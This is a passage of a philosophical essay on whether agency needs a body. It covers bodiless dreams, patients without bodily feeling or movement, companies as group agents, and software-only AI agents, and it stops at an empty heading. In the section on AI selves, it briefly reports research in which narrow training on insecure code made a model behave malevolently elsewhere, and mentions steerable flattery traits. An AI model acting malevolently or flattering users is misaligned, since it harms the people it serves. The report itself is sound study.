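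In ordinary dreams, by contrast, the dreamer often has a body and moves it, but has little control over attention and reasoning and doesn't notice this. Some of this control returns in lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Most bodiless dreams seem to be lucid. A vivid felt body therefore doesn't guarantee control over one's own mind, and that control isn't necessarily lost when the felt body is.

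The evidence concerns only how much control people felt they had. Metzinger points out that a dreamer may have the experience of knowing something without knowing anything, and a dreamer may likewise feel in control without being in control.

### Interviews about "nothingness"

Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, looked more closely at what people mean when they report such states, focusing on episodes during sleep in which people are aware, but not of any particular thing. From 573 respondents to an online survey, they shortlisted 38 who clearly remembered an episode from the past month, and interviewed 18 of them by video in sessions of about an hour and a half. The interviewers asked open questions about how the experience had unfolded and steered people away from general opinions about it. The published analysis covers 12 reports that came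 close to the state the researchers were studying.

All 12 people went through a phase that the researchers labelled "nothingness". For four of them, it began when a lucid dream dissolved. One of these four had deliberately dissolved the dream by taking up a meditation posture in it. Five others entered the phase while aware of falling asleep, and the remaining three suddenly found themselves in it.

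Most of the twelve had no bodily sensations during this phase, but ten still felt present in the experience. Three had a faint sense of being embodied, and one felt their body as a cloud of energy. Others said they had been a speck of light or the void itself. One person was aware only of a tapping or pulsing, with no sense that it was happening to anyone, and recognised the experience as their own only afterwards.

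Another participant identified with a sphere of light but, according to the researchers' classification, had no sense of being located anywhere. If that is accurate, people can identify with something without feeling located. That would count against the revised definition of the minimal self, and Metzinger and Windt would be wrong to reduce the self to a location. But the participant said both that the sphere "was ME" and that there had been no sense of self, so the report is weak evidence.

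Several people also described trying to do things. One, who felt no body, wanted to go as deep into the state as possible, but met what seemed to be an invisible barrier and accepted that they couldn't get through it. Two others tried to stay aware. Five of the 12 said that at some point they lacked control, for instance because they couldn't move or slipped into another phase against their will. People who felt little or no body therefore still had aims and noticed when they failed. This at least looks like meaningful agency, although they were only trying to affect their own state of mind.

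After careful questioning in interviews like these, some people still say that they were present without a body. The interviews don't measure how common the experience is, because the researchers picked people who reported something like it. It is also hard to separate the experience itself from what people added when recalling it, as with the person who claimed the tapping only afterwards. Nobody measured the participants' sleep, so some may have been awake. Most had heard of such states before, some through meditation traditions that treat them as an achievement, and one realised during the episode that it was exactly what the interviewers wanted.

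The coding was also uncertain. Three people sorted the descriptions into categories, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two coders from outside the project agreed less, at 0.36. Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues recommend waking people in a sleep laboratory and interviewing them at once, which would shorten the delay and establish whether they had been asleep.

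### Acting without feeling one's body

Dreamers lose the felt body only briefly, and their actions don't have to succeed in the outside world. Ian Waterman, known in the scientific literature as IW, has had to act in that world for decades without feeling most of his body. When he was 19, a viral infection led to the loss of the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of position and movement. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* (Torres, Cole and Poizner, 2014) reports that the loss affected everything below the neck but spared his sense of temperature and pain. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* (Pouw, Harrison and Dixon, 2022) cites later findings that his sense of pain is also impaired.

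The illness left his motor nerves intact, so his brain could still send commands to his muscles. But at first any movement put him at risk of falling, because he couldn't feel where his limbs were or prepare for how moving one part of his body would unbalance the rest. He taught himself to walk and grasp again by watching his body and planning each action in advance. When he can see what he is doing, his pointing looks much like anyone else's. But he has to think about everything, even sitting upright, and Torres and colleagues write that he cannot move if he cannot think. A head cold is enough to send him to bed.

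Waterman is an agent by almost any standard. He acts for reasons and can say what they are, and he set himself a difficult goal and reached it. His case is therefore strong evidence that acting in the world doesn't require the usual feeling of one's body from within. But he still relies on visual feedback, and most of his actions on objects fail without it.

Gesture once seemed an exception. In 1998 and 2002, the psychologist David McNeill and his collaborators asked Waterman to retell a cartoon, sometimes with a screen under his chin that kept him from seeing his hands. His gestures still matched his words and seemed to keep time with them. Once, he appeared not to know that he was gesturing. McNeill concluded that the brain has a link between thought, language and the hands that is separate from its control of other actions.

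Pouw and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with software that tracks body movement. They found that when Waterman couldn't see his hands, the timing between his gestures and speech became slightly more variable. He also gestured more forcefully, and the stressed parts of his speech coincided more closely with the forceful moments of his gestures. More forceful gestures went with larger movements of the head, which he can feel. He may therefore be picking up the effects of his hand movements through his head, neck and voice. If so, Waterman, the best-known example of a person acting without bodily feedback, was relying on it indirectly.

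Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, offer an account of why sight could take over from feeling. On their view, people first move more or less at random and learn which effects follow from which muscle commands. Later they produce a movement by bringing to mind the effect they want. Whether they feel or see that effect makes little difference to control, and a match between the intended and actual effects produces a sense of agency either way.

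According to Liesner and Kunde, people feel that a body is their own because it is the only object that gives them the sensation of touch, though they can see many others being touched. They cite an experiment in which participants moved a cursor with a hand they couldn't see. The cursor seemed to some degree to belong to them when it moved in the same direction as the hand, but not when it moved in the opposite direction, although they controlled it equally well in both cases.

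If this is right, people who lose their sense of touch and of body position should keep their sense of agency but have trouble feeling that their body is theirs. Some of them describe the body as a tool for affecting their surroundings, and some recall feeling disembodied, as if floating, after the loss began. Liesner and Kunde acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the missing signals cause the weaker sense of ownership. The condition is so rare that researchers know of only a few cases worldwide.

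Spinal cord injury is more common, and it can interrupt signals in both directions between the brain and the body below the injury. Moro, Scandola and Aglioti (2022), in *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us*, regard it as a particularly good test of the body's role in the mind because it does not damage the brain. Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, found that 30 patients felt more detached from their bodies than 16 healthy people did. *Towards multiple interactions of inner and outer sensations in corporeal awareness* reports that some people with such injuries regularly touch themselves to make sure that they have a body and exist.

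The detachment usually has limits. *A Functionally Relevant Tool for the Body following Spinal Cord Injury* reports that most patients still perceive their legs as their own, though they can neither feel nor use them. The legs send no private signal of the kind that Liesner and Kunde consider essential, so sight, memory or knowledge may sustain a sense of ownership that touch once established. People who touch their legs for reassurance can still act on their doubt, even though losing part of the felt body has unsettled their sense of themselves.

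### Acting with almost no movement

People with locked-in syndrome lose movement rather than feeling, the reverse of Waterman's situation. The cause is usually a brainstem stroke, which paralyses the limbs and face and prevents speech but leaves the person conscious. *Locked-in syndrome* (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types. In the classic type, people can still blink and move their eyes up and down. In the incomplete type, they have some other movement as well, and in the total type they cannot move even their eyes. Many people with the syndrome use blinks or eye movements to answer yes or no, or to operate a computer.

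In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues report that they sent questionnaires to 197 people in France in 2007, received 67 back, and wrote to those 67 again in 2013. Respondents rated their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period they could remember, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Of the 30 people who gave a rating in both years, 21 rated their lives the same or higher the second time. People whose physical condition had worsened did not give significantly lower ratings than the rest. People who depended on a yes-no code gave significantly lower ratings, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis took suicidal thoughts into account.

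In *The body social*, Kyselo (2014) uses earlier findings of this kind to argue that the self is not simply the body. If it were, she reasons, paralysis of nearly the whole body should make people's lives much worse. But patients report being about as well off as other people, and what matters to them is dealing with others and being recognised by them. She concludes that they experience their condition as more social than physiological.

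Kyselo is an enactivist and wants to keep the body in her account of the self. She proposes that a human self maintains itself through relations with other people, somewhat as a cell maintains itself through exchanges with its surroundings. It must stay distinct from others while continuing to take part in life with them. The body makes both possible but is not identical with the self. On this account, a person who can communicate only by blinking still has a self as long as someone is there to interpret the blinks.

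In *Locked-in syndrome*, Kyselo and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2015) compare how well three ideas of embodiment can account for the syndrome. The sensorimotor approach explains perception by what people know about how their movements change what they sense, so patients who can barely move but think normally are an obvious difficulty for it. Extended cognition allows tools outside the body to be part of a person's thinking. Kyselo and Di Paolo favour enactivism because it equates embodiment with "forms of agency that do not disappear with body paralysis".

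Kyselo concludes more from the quality-of-life evidence than it supports. People's ratings of their lives measure satisfaction, which may be high or low however much the self has changed. Rousseau and colleagues note that people who fall ill often change the standard by which they judge their lives. Only about a fifth of the people they first wrote to answered both times, and those who did may well have been coping better than the rest. Results for the first 67 were also mixed, since 27% had suicidal thoughts.

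Patients' sense of identity would be more relevant. Some accounts of locked-in syndrome stress that patients feel they are still the same person, but there is little systematic evidence on this. *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked-in syndrome* (Maciejewicz, 2022) describes patients' experience as poorly understood and calls for research into their sense of continuity.

These patients have also lost less of the body than it may seem. In the French survey, 44% had chronic pain in 2007, so those patients could certainly feel their bodies. About six in ten could get around by themselves in an electric wheelchair. Everyone surveyed could communicate, so they still had the means to act. Someone who spells out a request to open the window has done something, even though another person opens it. The total type would be a harder test, because the patient may have intentions that nobody else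 can detect. It would show at most that someone can remain a thinking agent when their movements have stopped.

One problem with Kyselo and Di Paolo's reply is that if embodiment consists in whatever forms of agency survive paralysis, no paralysed agent could count as evidence against their view. Enactivists can answer that by the body they mean, specifically, the living system that keeps itself going, and that this system is still at work in every patient. That is true, but the brain is still at work in every patient too. Locked-in syndrome therefore fits both the enactive view and the view that a brain is enough for agency, and gives little reason to prefer either.

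### Living bodies with a past

The most serious objection to using these cases is that the dreamers and patients lost only the felt body. They all still had living bodies, and they had acted with those bodies for years before they stopped feeling them. Someone who thinks that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own can accept everything the dreamers and patients report without giving up that view.

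Windt's work on sleep strengthens this objection, because the dreaming brain is only partly cut off from the body. When experimenters inflated a blood-pressure cuff around people's legs during REM sleep, the stage in which vivid dreams are most common, some dreamed of painful shoes they couldn't take off, or of a horse stepping on another character's leg. Dreams of being unable to run away may reflect the sleeper's lack of muscle movement.

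Windt thinks the state of the sleeper's body may help explain dreams in which the dreamer doesn't experience having a body. Dreamers see and move their bodies far more often than they feel touch or pain. Amputees sometimes dream that a missing limb is back, and they can see and move it, but they don't feel the tingling and pain of the phantom limb they feel when awake. The brain may not produce such sensations by itself when it receives few signals from the body. A bodiless dream would then be an extreme result of sleep reducing those signals.

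The same distinction reconciles bodiless dreams with Stapleton and Froese's view that a minimal self develops from sensing the inside of one's body. The sleeping brain still receives signals from the heart and lungs, and those signals might support a sense of self without appearing in the dream. Bodiless dreams are a problem only for the stronger claim that people must experience themselves as bodies whenever they experience themselves.

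A separate problem is that these people had felt bodies before they lost them. Waterman had moved normally for 19 years when he fell ill, and he now moves partly by imagining where his limbs should be. If Liesner and Kunde are right about how people learn to act, people can move on purpose only after discovering what their movements do. The dreamer who worried about an examination had presumably also learned about books and examinations as an embodied person.

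But something can be necessary for acquiring an ability without being necessary for using it. People taught to read can go on reading after their teacher has died. If the bodily past is like the teacher, the cases still show that a person who has learned how to act can do so without much of the felt body. The comparison doesn't entirely fit Waterman, since he guides his movements with images of a body. It fits better for someone trying to stay aware in a dream that contains nothing.

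A person who had never had touch or any sense of position would be a better test of whether the past matters. That person would still have a living body, and probably sight and hearing to learn from. Avicenna's flying man also has no past, because he comes into existence fully grown. He is a purer case than any dreamer or patient, but he is imaginary, so nobody can ask him what he experiences, and he still has a body that he doesn't know about.

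## Companies as agents with no body of their own

The dreamers and patients all kept their living bodies, whatever they could feel. A company may own buildings and machines, but it has no living body, and it can sign a contract only if somebody signs for it. Yet List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that companies and some other groups are agents over and above the people in them. If they are right, an agent needs no body of its own, though it may still depend on people's bodies.

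### What makes a group an agent

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives the definition of an agent that he and Pettit use. An agent has states that represent how things are ("beliefs"), states that represent how it would like them to be ("desires"), and the capacity to act on its desires in line with its beliefs. A state counts as a belief or a desire because of its function in the system, whatever the system is made of. One of their examples is a simple robot that scans a table for bottles lying on their sides and sets them upright.

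People can act together without forming an agent of this kind. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. They succeed, but they have no procedure for making another plan, so nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has such a procedure, which stays in place when the staff change.

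List draws on economics to argue that such groups really are agents. The best theories of how firms behave in markets treat them as having beliefs and desires, and he thinks we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories refer to. He doesn't extend this to thermostats, because they have a simpler mechanical explanation. A sceptic can say the same about companies, since everything a company does can in principle be explained by what its employees think and do. List and Pettit answer that a company's opinions can differ from those of its members.

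### How a board can reach a view that most directors reject

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to open a shop abroad. They agree that the company should open it if there is enough demand and the company can afford it, and not otherwise. They vote on each question separately.

| | Is there enough demand? | Can the company afford it? | Should it open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
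| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. If the company adopts them, it holds that both conditions for opening the shop are met and that it should not open it, a position staff can't act on.

Other voting rules don't remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that some combinations of members' opinions will leave a group with inconsistent or incomplete views if its procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. Requiring unanimity, for example, avoids the contradiction but leaves all three of the directors' questions undecided.

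Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If they find a contradiction, they discuss which result to give up. Whichever of their three results the directors give up, the company ends up with a view that two of the three directors reject. For example, if they keep their answers about demand and cost, the company opens the shop, although A and C both think it shouldn't.

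A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but if the court votes on each ground separately, each gets only one vote and the court refuses the retrial. If there were a third possible ground and each judge accepted a different one, all three judges would favour a retrial and the court would still refuse it.

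These results assume that members vote sincerely. Director A could block the shop by voting "no" on demand, whatever A thinks, because a majority would then vote that demand is too low. Critics of group agency argue that explaining the company's view requires looking at the directors' tactics. That may often be true for a small board, but the staff still act on the resulting view, just as a person may act on a belief that somebody tricked them into holding.

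The voting example shows that nobody can work out a company's opinions by counting its members' opinions on each question, but it doesn't by itself show that the company is an agent. Pettit accepts that the members remain in charge, and they decide how to repair the contradiction. The case for agency also requires the company to act on its opinions, and some philosophers think it can't.

### The objection that all action is bodily movement

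In Davidson's essay *Agency* (1971), a queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. Davidson counts moving her hand and killing the king as one action under two descriptions, because she does nothing more after moving her hand and the poison then kills him. Whenever someone does one thing by doing another, he traces what they did back to a primitive action, which is one they don't do by doing something else. He argues that primitive actions are bodily movements, and so "we never do more than move our bodies."

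A company has no body to move. If Davidson is right, it seems that when a director signs a contract, the director acts and the company doesn't. Davidson does consider people who act through others. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we won't say that Jones shot Clifford, but we may say that Jones killed him. This doesn't obviously show that a company can act, because Jones had to do something first, such as speak to Smith, and whenever a company seems to do something first, a member does it.

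The strength of the objection depends on what counts as a bodily movement. Davidson wanted the phrase to cover standing still, and even deciding and computing. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, defends Davidson by distinguishing a person's moving their arm from the arm's rising. The action is the moving, which consists in bringing about the internal events that make the arm rise. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects that a paralysed patient may try to move an arm and fail. Whether the arm moves is therefore also partly up to nature, so it might be more accurate to say that we never do more than try. Both accounts give more importance to what happens before the limb moves than to the limb itself.

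### Brain interfaces, drones and virtual bodies

Himmelreich, in *Agency and Embodiment*, breaks the strict version of the objection into three requirements:

1. An agent must perform the action herself.
2. To perform it, her body must move.
3. Her body is her biological body, and nothing else counts as part of it.

Himmelreich finds support for these three requirements in various theories of action, though he doubts that Davidson would accept them all. Mental arithmetic and failing to help a friend are obvious exceptions, since neither has to involve movement. He therefore tests the requirements on overt actions, such as breaking a window, which philosophers usually think do require movement.

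Twin Jim breaks the window of a garden shed by throwing a stone. Jim breaks one with a ball-shooting machine that he controls through a brain interface while his body stays still. Himmelreich argues that a change of tools shouldn't turn an action into a mere event, so Jim also acts when he breaks the window. Every action has an agent, and an agent must have mental states. The machine has none, so Jim is the agent. But the three requirements together imply that he isn't, because his biological body didn't move, so at least one requirement must be false.

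One objection is that Jim acted only when he loaded and aimed the machine, and that the broken window was just a consequence. Himmelreich replies that Jim could have loaded and aimed it and then decided not to fire. Calling Jim's action a mental one, as Davidson's generous reading allows, gives up the requirement that the agent's body visibly move, so that reading can no longer exclude companies merely because they have no limbs.

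Under the strict requirements, a pilot who flies a drone through a brain interface would not be acting either, nor would a person who controls a virtual figure in the same way. Himmelreich describes two ways to avoid this result. If we drop the second requirement, the pilot performs the patrol although only the drone moves. If we drop the third, some artificial objects can be parts of a person's body. This is plausible for a permanently attached artificial limb. It is perhaps also plausible for the artificial humanoid body used by Jake, an imaginary paraplegic who logs into it, perceives everything from there and is unaware of his biological body. It is less plausible for a machine standing in Jim's garden.

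Companies have no bodies of their own, so they can be agents only if the first requirement is dropped. When a spokesperson reads out a president's statement, the president may be the agent of an action that the spokesperson performs. Himmelreich calls this a proxy action, and thinks that if groups act at all, they act in this way. An agent must still have a mind, and somebody or something must still carry out the action. Himmelreich leaves open whether groups have minds. List and Pettit's definition would give them minds of a sort, since it identifies beliefs and desires by their function.

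However, Himmelreich's best cases don't extend to companies. Jim, the drone pilot and Jake all perform their actions themselves, so one can accept everything he says about them and still insist on the first requirement. They also have living brains. The president doesn't read the statement but presumably did something to authorise it, and Himmelreich doesn't explain what would replace authorisation for an agent that has never done anything itself.

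Pettit's account suggests that a director's signature belongs to the company, and commits it, because the signature follows from procedures that the members go along with. The company needn't have acted first. Someone who thinks that only the members act can accept this explanation and treat "the company signed" as a summary of what the members did. The argument against that view has to rest on the voting example, in which the company pursues a plan that most of its directors think is wrong.

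### Whether a company borrows its members' bodies

If a body is whatever an agent controls, a company might have a body made up of its employees while they are at work. Its buyers would notice prices and its drivers would deliver goods, so together they look like a sensorimotor body.

Employees look more like a company's proxies than parts of its body. A hand doesn't have to understand or accept what its owner is doing. Pettit holds that the members of a human group must knowingly go along with it, unlike ants or bees, whose contributions to the colony are more or less automatic. The members needn't do so freely, since a worker may take a job because the alternative is starvation. Even so, that worker can refuse an order and has a life that the company doesn't control.

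The philosopher Carol Rovane makes a bolder proposal. As Collins explains it in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, the periods in which a person acts for a group belong to the group and not to the individual agent. A university lecturer's body would then belong to the university part of the time. The proposal may be reasonable for decisions, but it is strange when applied to a living body, because the lecturer's heart and lungs keep the same organism alive at work and at home. Collins doesn't rely on Rovane's proposal and accepts that groups have no mouths or tongues of their own.

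If List and Pettit's definition of agency is adequate, companies therefore count against the claim that every agent must have its own living body. They don't show that an agent could exist without any living bodies involved, because people with living bodies made every decision in the example.

### A self and something to lose

Companies have something like a point of view on themselves. A person who announces an intention and then fails to act on it may claim to have misjudged their own mind. Pettit argues that a company can't use this excuse, because its authorised spokesperson creates the company's intention by announcing it, rather than reporting one that already existed. The company can also give up the excuse that it changed its mind, by making a pledge that it has good reason to keep.

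The announcement has this power because the members accept the spokesperson's authority. A company's agency therefore depends on recognition, unlike a bacterium's. But that recognition comes from the people who make up the company, so an outsider who takes an empty office with a brass plate for a working business is mistaken.

None of this gives a company the kind of minimal self that involves feeling one's own body. List thinks companies can be aware of facts, in the sense that they can store, report and use information, but probably experience nothing. His argument uses integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. To measure this, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, and calculates how uncertain A's next state is when A's present state is known but B's is random. One then repeats the calculation with A and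 B swapped and adds the two results. The theory's measure, Φ, is this sum for the division where the parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes.

List expects Φ to be low for companies. Their departments work fairly independently, a board could keep much of its order even if some of its members behaved randomly, and most of the information processing happens inside individual heads. He estimates that a company's Φ would be far below a mouse brain's, but he doesn't calculate either figure, and the theory is controversial. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious because it is so highly integrated.

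A company can have something to lose without feeling anything. It has to earn money to pay its staff, and it replaces those who leave, somewhat as a cell replaces its components. If it stops doing this, it falls apart, even if it remains registered. Barandiaran and colleagues, who allow for agents made of self-sustaining social habits, could take this comparison seriously, but Stapleton and Froese, who insist on a biological body, would reject it.

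Whether a company can care about failing is harder to settle. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can have moral obligations without being conscious. Collins (2022), in *I, VOLKSWAGEN*, finds it puzzling that philosophers who compare groups to complicated robots also blame groups for wrongdoing, since nobody blames robots. She proposes that a group can feel through its members. If a university falls in the rankings, a lecturer who privately does not care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university if the lecturer feels it because of the role, while performing it, and takes up the university's point of view.

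Collins agrees that only the lecturer feels anything here. The university contributes the role and the judgement that falling in the rankings is bad. This may be enough to call the emotion the university's, but the capacity to feel it comes from a person with a felt body. If all its staff did their jobs with complete indifference, a university could still go bankrupt, but Collins would have no feeling to attribute to it.

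## AI agents that act only through software

A company has no living body of its own, but people carry out everything it does. An AI agent, by contrast, can finish a piece of work without any person acting between the request and the result. Many such agents work only on files, programs and websites, and control no robot or other machinery.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates from the text so far how likely each possible next token is, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A model on its own can explain how to repair a program, but it can't open the program and repair it.

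As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, engineers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness. This is ordinary code that prepares the text for the model, reads the output, runs any tool call it contains, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A tool may be a file search, a web browser or a way of running code.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a booking program that rejects 29 February. The harness gives the model this request and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a request to search for the code that checks dates. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then outputs a request for the file, which sets the length of February to 28 days in every year. Next, the model outputs a correction that adds a day in years divisible by four, along with a request to run the program's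 tests. One test fails because 2100 is divisible by four but is not a leap year. The harness adds the error message to the text, the model writes a better rule, and every test passes. The model's next output is a message to the user with no tool request, so the harness stops.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. The accumulated text and the files hold what the agent has found out about the task. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The harness keeps the notes and supplies them to the model at every step. If they grow too long, it can have the model summarize them and continue from the summary.

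The returned results are important because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros expected errors to accumulate this way whenever no human corrected them. In 2024, they thought it was too early to say whether language models could operate even "as if" they were agents.

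Agents have since improved a great deal. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures the share of real paid freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and later agents have done much better. Van Duijn and colleagues cover agents that assist with coding, medicine, trading and scientific discovery. A system that does such work operates as if it had goals, but Barandiaran and Almendros don't use performance to decide whether it really is an agent.

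### What sort of body the agent has

The booking agent has a body in the weakest sense, physical realisation, because it runs on computers in a data centre. It has no living body, and nobody has found evidence of a felt one. Whether it has a sensorimotor body is less clear. The agent reads files, changes them and reads the result, so it has the necessary feedback loop if files count as its surroundings.

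Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, describes language models as disembodied because they don't interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world through a body that occupies one part of it. For example, he contrasts a cook, who can't freeze while a pan is boiling because it will boil over, with a language model, which an operator can suspend between two tokens for as long as they like without changing the eventual output.

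Shanahan is writing about chatbots of early 2024 and sets tool use aside, but tools weaken his contrast. The booking agent could stop for a week without consequences if nobody else was using the files, but an agent defending a website against an attack could not, because the attack would continue. However, tools don't give the agent a position among the files, whereas the cook is in the kitchen and sees it from one side.

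Barandiaran and Almendros write that tools define the "bodies" of AI agents that act only through software. Their quotation marks are reasonable, since an engineer can add or remove a tool between steps, while people keep much the same body from task to task and learn what it can do. But if agency requires only a feedback loop with something outside the system, a software agent that makes bookings has one.

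### Which thing would be the self

Suppose the user asks why the agent changed the rule, and it replies, "I saw that 2100 isn't a leap year." The "I" could refer to several things, which no longer coincide when another user starts a task or the company replaces the model halfway through a task.

| What the self would be | Another user starts a task | The company replaces the model mid-task |
|---|---|---|
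| The weights | Same self | New self |
| One running copy | Another self | New self |
| The conversation thread | Another self | Same self |
| The trained character | Same self | Same self, if the new model has the same character |
| The whole set-up with its tools | Depends on whether the tasks share memory and tools | Probably the same self |

The weights are the simplest candidate for the agent, but they are an abstract mathematical object that doesn't change during a conversation. The same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another. The hardware is no better a candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

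Many philosophers therefore prefer to identify what users talk to with something tied to a single conversation. A running copy, or "virtual instance", is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. If the company changes models partway through, the conversation has two running copies in succession. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead chooses the thread of memory that continues through the conversation. He calls what users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that one can interpret their behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without settling whether they really have any. He compares these cases to the television series *Severance*, whose characters can't remember their home lives at work or their work at home.

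The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a continuing self lasts through a conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights link one step of the model to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the links are much richer, because the model stores sets of numbers for each token and later steps can draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. They conclude that the running copy of the model has something like psychological continuity, and that switching models breaks it.

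Their reply shows that each step depends on much more than the visible words. But an engineer could delete the stored numbers and rebuild them by running the same model over the same transcript. So Birch could say that the transcript and the weights determine everything that continues.

The trained character is a different sort of candidate. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) notes that users recognise some responses as typical of Anthropic's model Claude, and compares this to recognising an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. Loi admits that users may be recognising only a few stock phrases, and proposes testing whether they still succeed when researchers remove those phrases and the brand name. Research on the inner workings of models gives better evidence that characters are real. Beckmann and Butlin describe cases where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing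 insecure code, makes it behave malevolently in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting the activity along them.

A character can be real and affect behaviour. But Loi points out that another model or a human parodist could have the same character, and that Claude can drop it on request. Just as Gilmour's style doesn't play the guitar, the character is better understood as how the booking agent works than as what repairs the program.

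The case for identifying an agent with its whole set-up is stronger for agents with tools than for chatbots. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a formal model that locates an agent's identity in its scaffold, the structure around the language model that determines what information reaches it. Storing information doesn't by itself make it an active part of the agent's identity. If a booking agent has a saved note not to touch the payment code, but the scaffold fails to load it, the note can't affect what the agent does next. The set-up can also outlast a running copy of the model, for example when the scaffold continues a long task in a fresh copy with a summary of the work so far.

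Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to look for the one correct answer to what a chatbot's "I" refers to. If a chatbot says that it is still learning and that the conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond that conversation. If it denies having said something that it said in another window, "I" must refer to something within this one. People can use the word both ways without confusion. He adds that users can copy, edit and merge transcripts, which nobody can do to a human self, and that each candidate for a lasting self fails when examined.

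This is persuasive about the word "I", but a theory of agency still needs an account of what acts. In the booking task, the running copy and its harness are enough to count as what acts, since together they processed the error message and changed the file. What we identify as the self matters more for deciding whether anything can go well or badly for the agent.

### The case for calling it an automaton

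Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the three conditions that Barandiaran and others had earlier applied to the bacterium. They conclude that the models fail two and only partly meet the third.

The first is individuality. A bacterium's activity produces the bacterium, but a model's activity doesn't produce or maintain the model, or change its weights. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is, since the text, the weights and the hardware are all candidates. An enactivist can attribute the difficulty of identifying a self to this lack of individuality, because people have to choose a boundary for the booking agent, whereas a cell makes its own.

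Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models also lack norms of their own. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error that engineers chose, and the model's existence isn't at risk if it does badly. As evidence, they cite the finding that models could often identify mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but didn't notice them otherwise. The booking agent doesn't fit this description well, because it made a correction after the failed test without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the standard still came from whoever wrote the test.

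Barandiaran and Almendros regard interactional asymmetry, the requirement that a system be a source of its own activity, as partly met. A chatbot waits for a prompt and reacts to it. But an agent's output becomes part of its later input, and they allow that such systems partly escape mere reaction "by rewriting the landscape they roll through". The booking agent chose which file to open, and the file's contents shaped what it did next. The user still had to start it, but employees also often begin a job because someone told them to.

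Barandiaran and Almendros call the language model an automaton, a system that runs without supervision but doesn't define its own identity or norms. They distinguish an operation, whose purpose is defined from outside, from an action, whose purpose is defined by the agent performing it. They use "task" for something that could be either. By these definitions, repairing the booking program is an action when a programmer does it and an operation when the software does. This vocabulary is useful for describing the disagreement, but it doesn't give a further reason for classifying the software's repair as one or the other.

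Barandiaran and Almendros still think automata matter. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" because its training text contains the purposes and experience of the people who wrote it, and they think working with such systems changes human agency. A hammer helps someone carry out an intention they already have, whereas a model that completes a writer's half-finished sentence helps form the intention, and the writer may find it hard to say afterwards whose idea it was. They call this "midtended" agency. The idea fits sentence completion better than the booking task, where the user stated a goal and then had no part in the work.

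Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue mainly that designers and training data fix the systems' objectives in advance, so the systems only appear to direct themselves toward goals. They don't require consciousness for basic agency, and they leave open that a future system might have such agency.

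This is harder to accept given their own comparison between AI systems and people who have grown up under severe oppression. They say the two are alike because both have values that others imposed on them and that they can't critically revise. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they are certainly agents. If the comparison is good, imposed values are a reason to deny that AI systems are autonomous, but not to deny that they act.

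### Whether a sense of embodiment is enough

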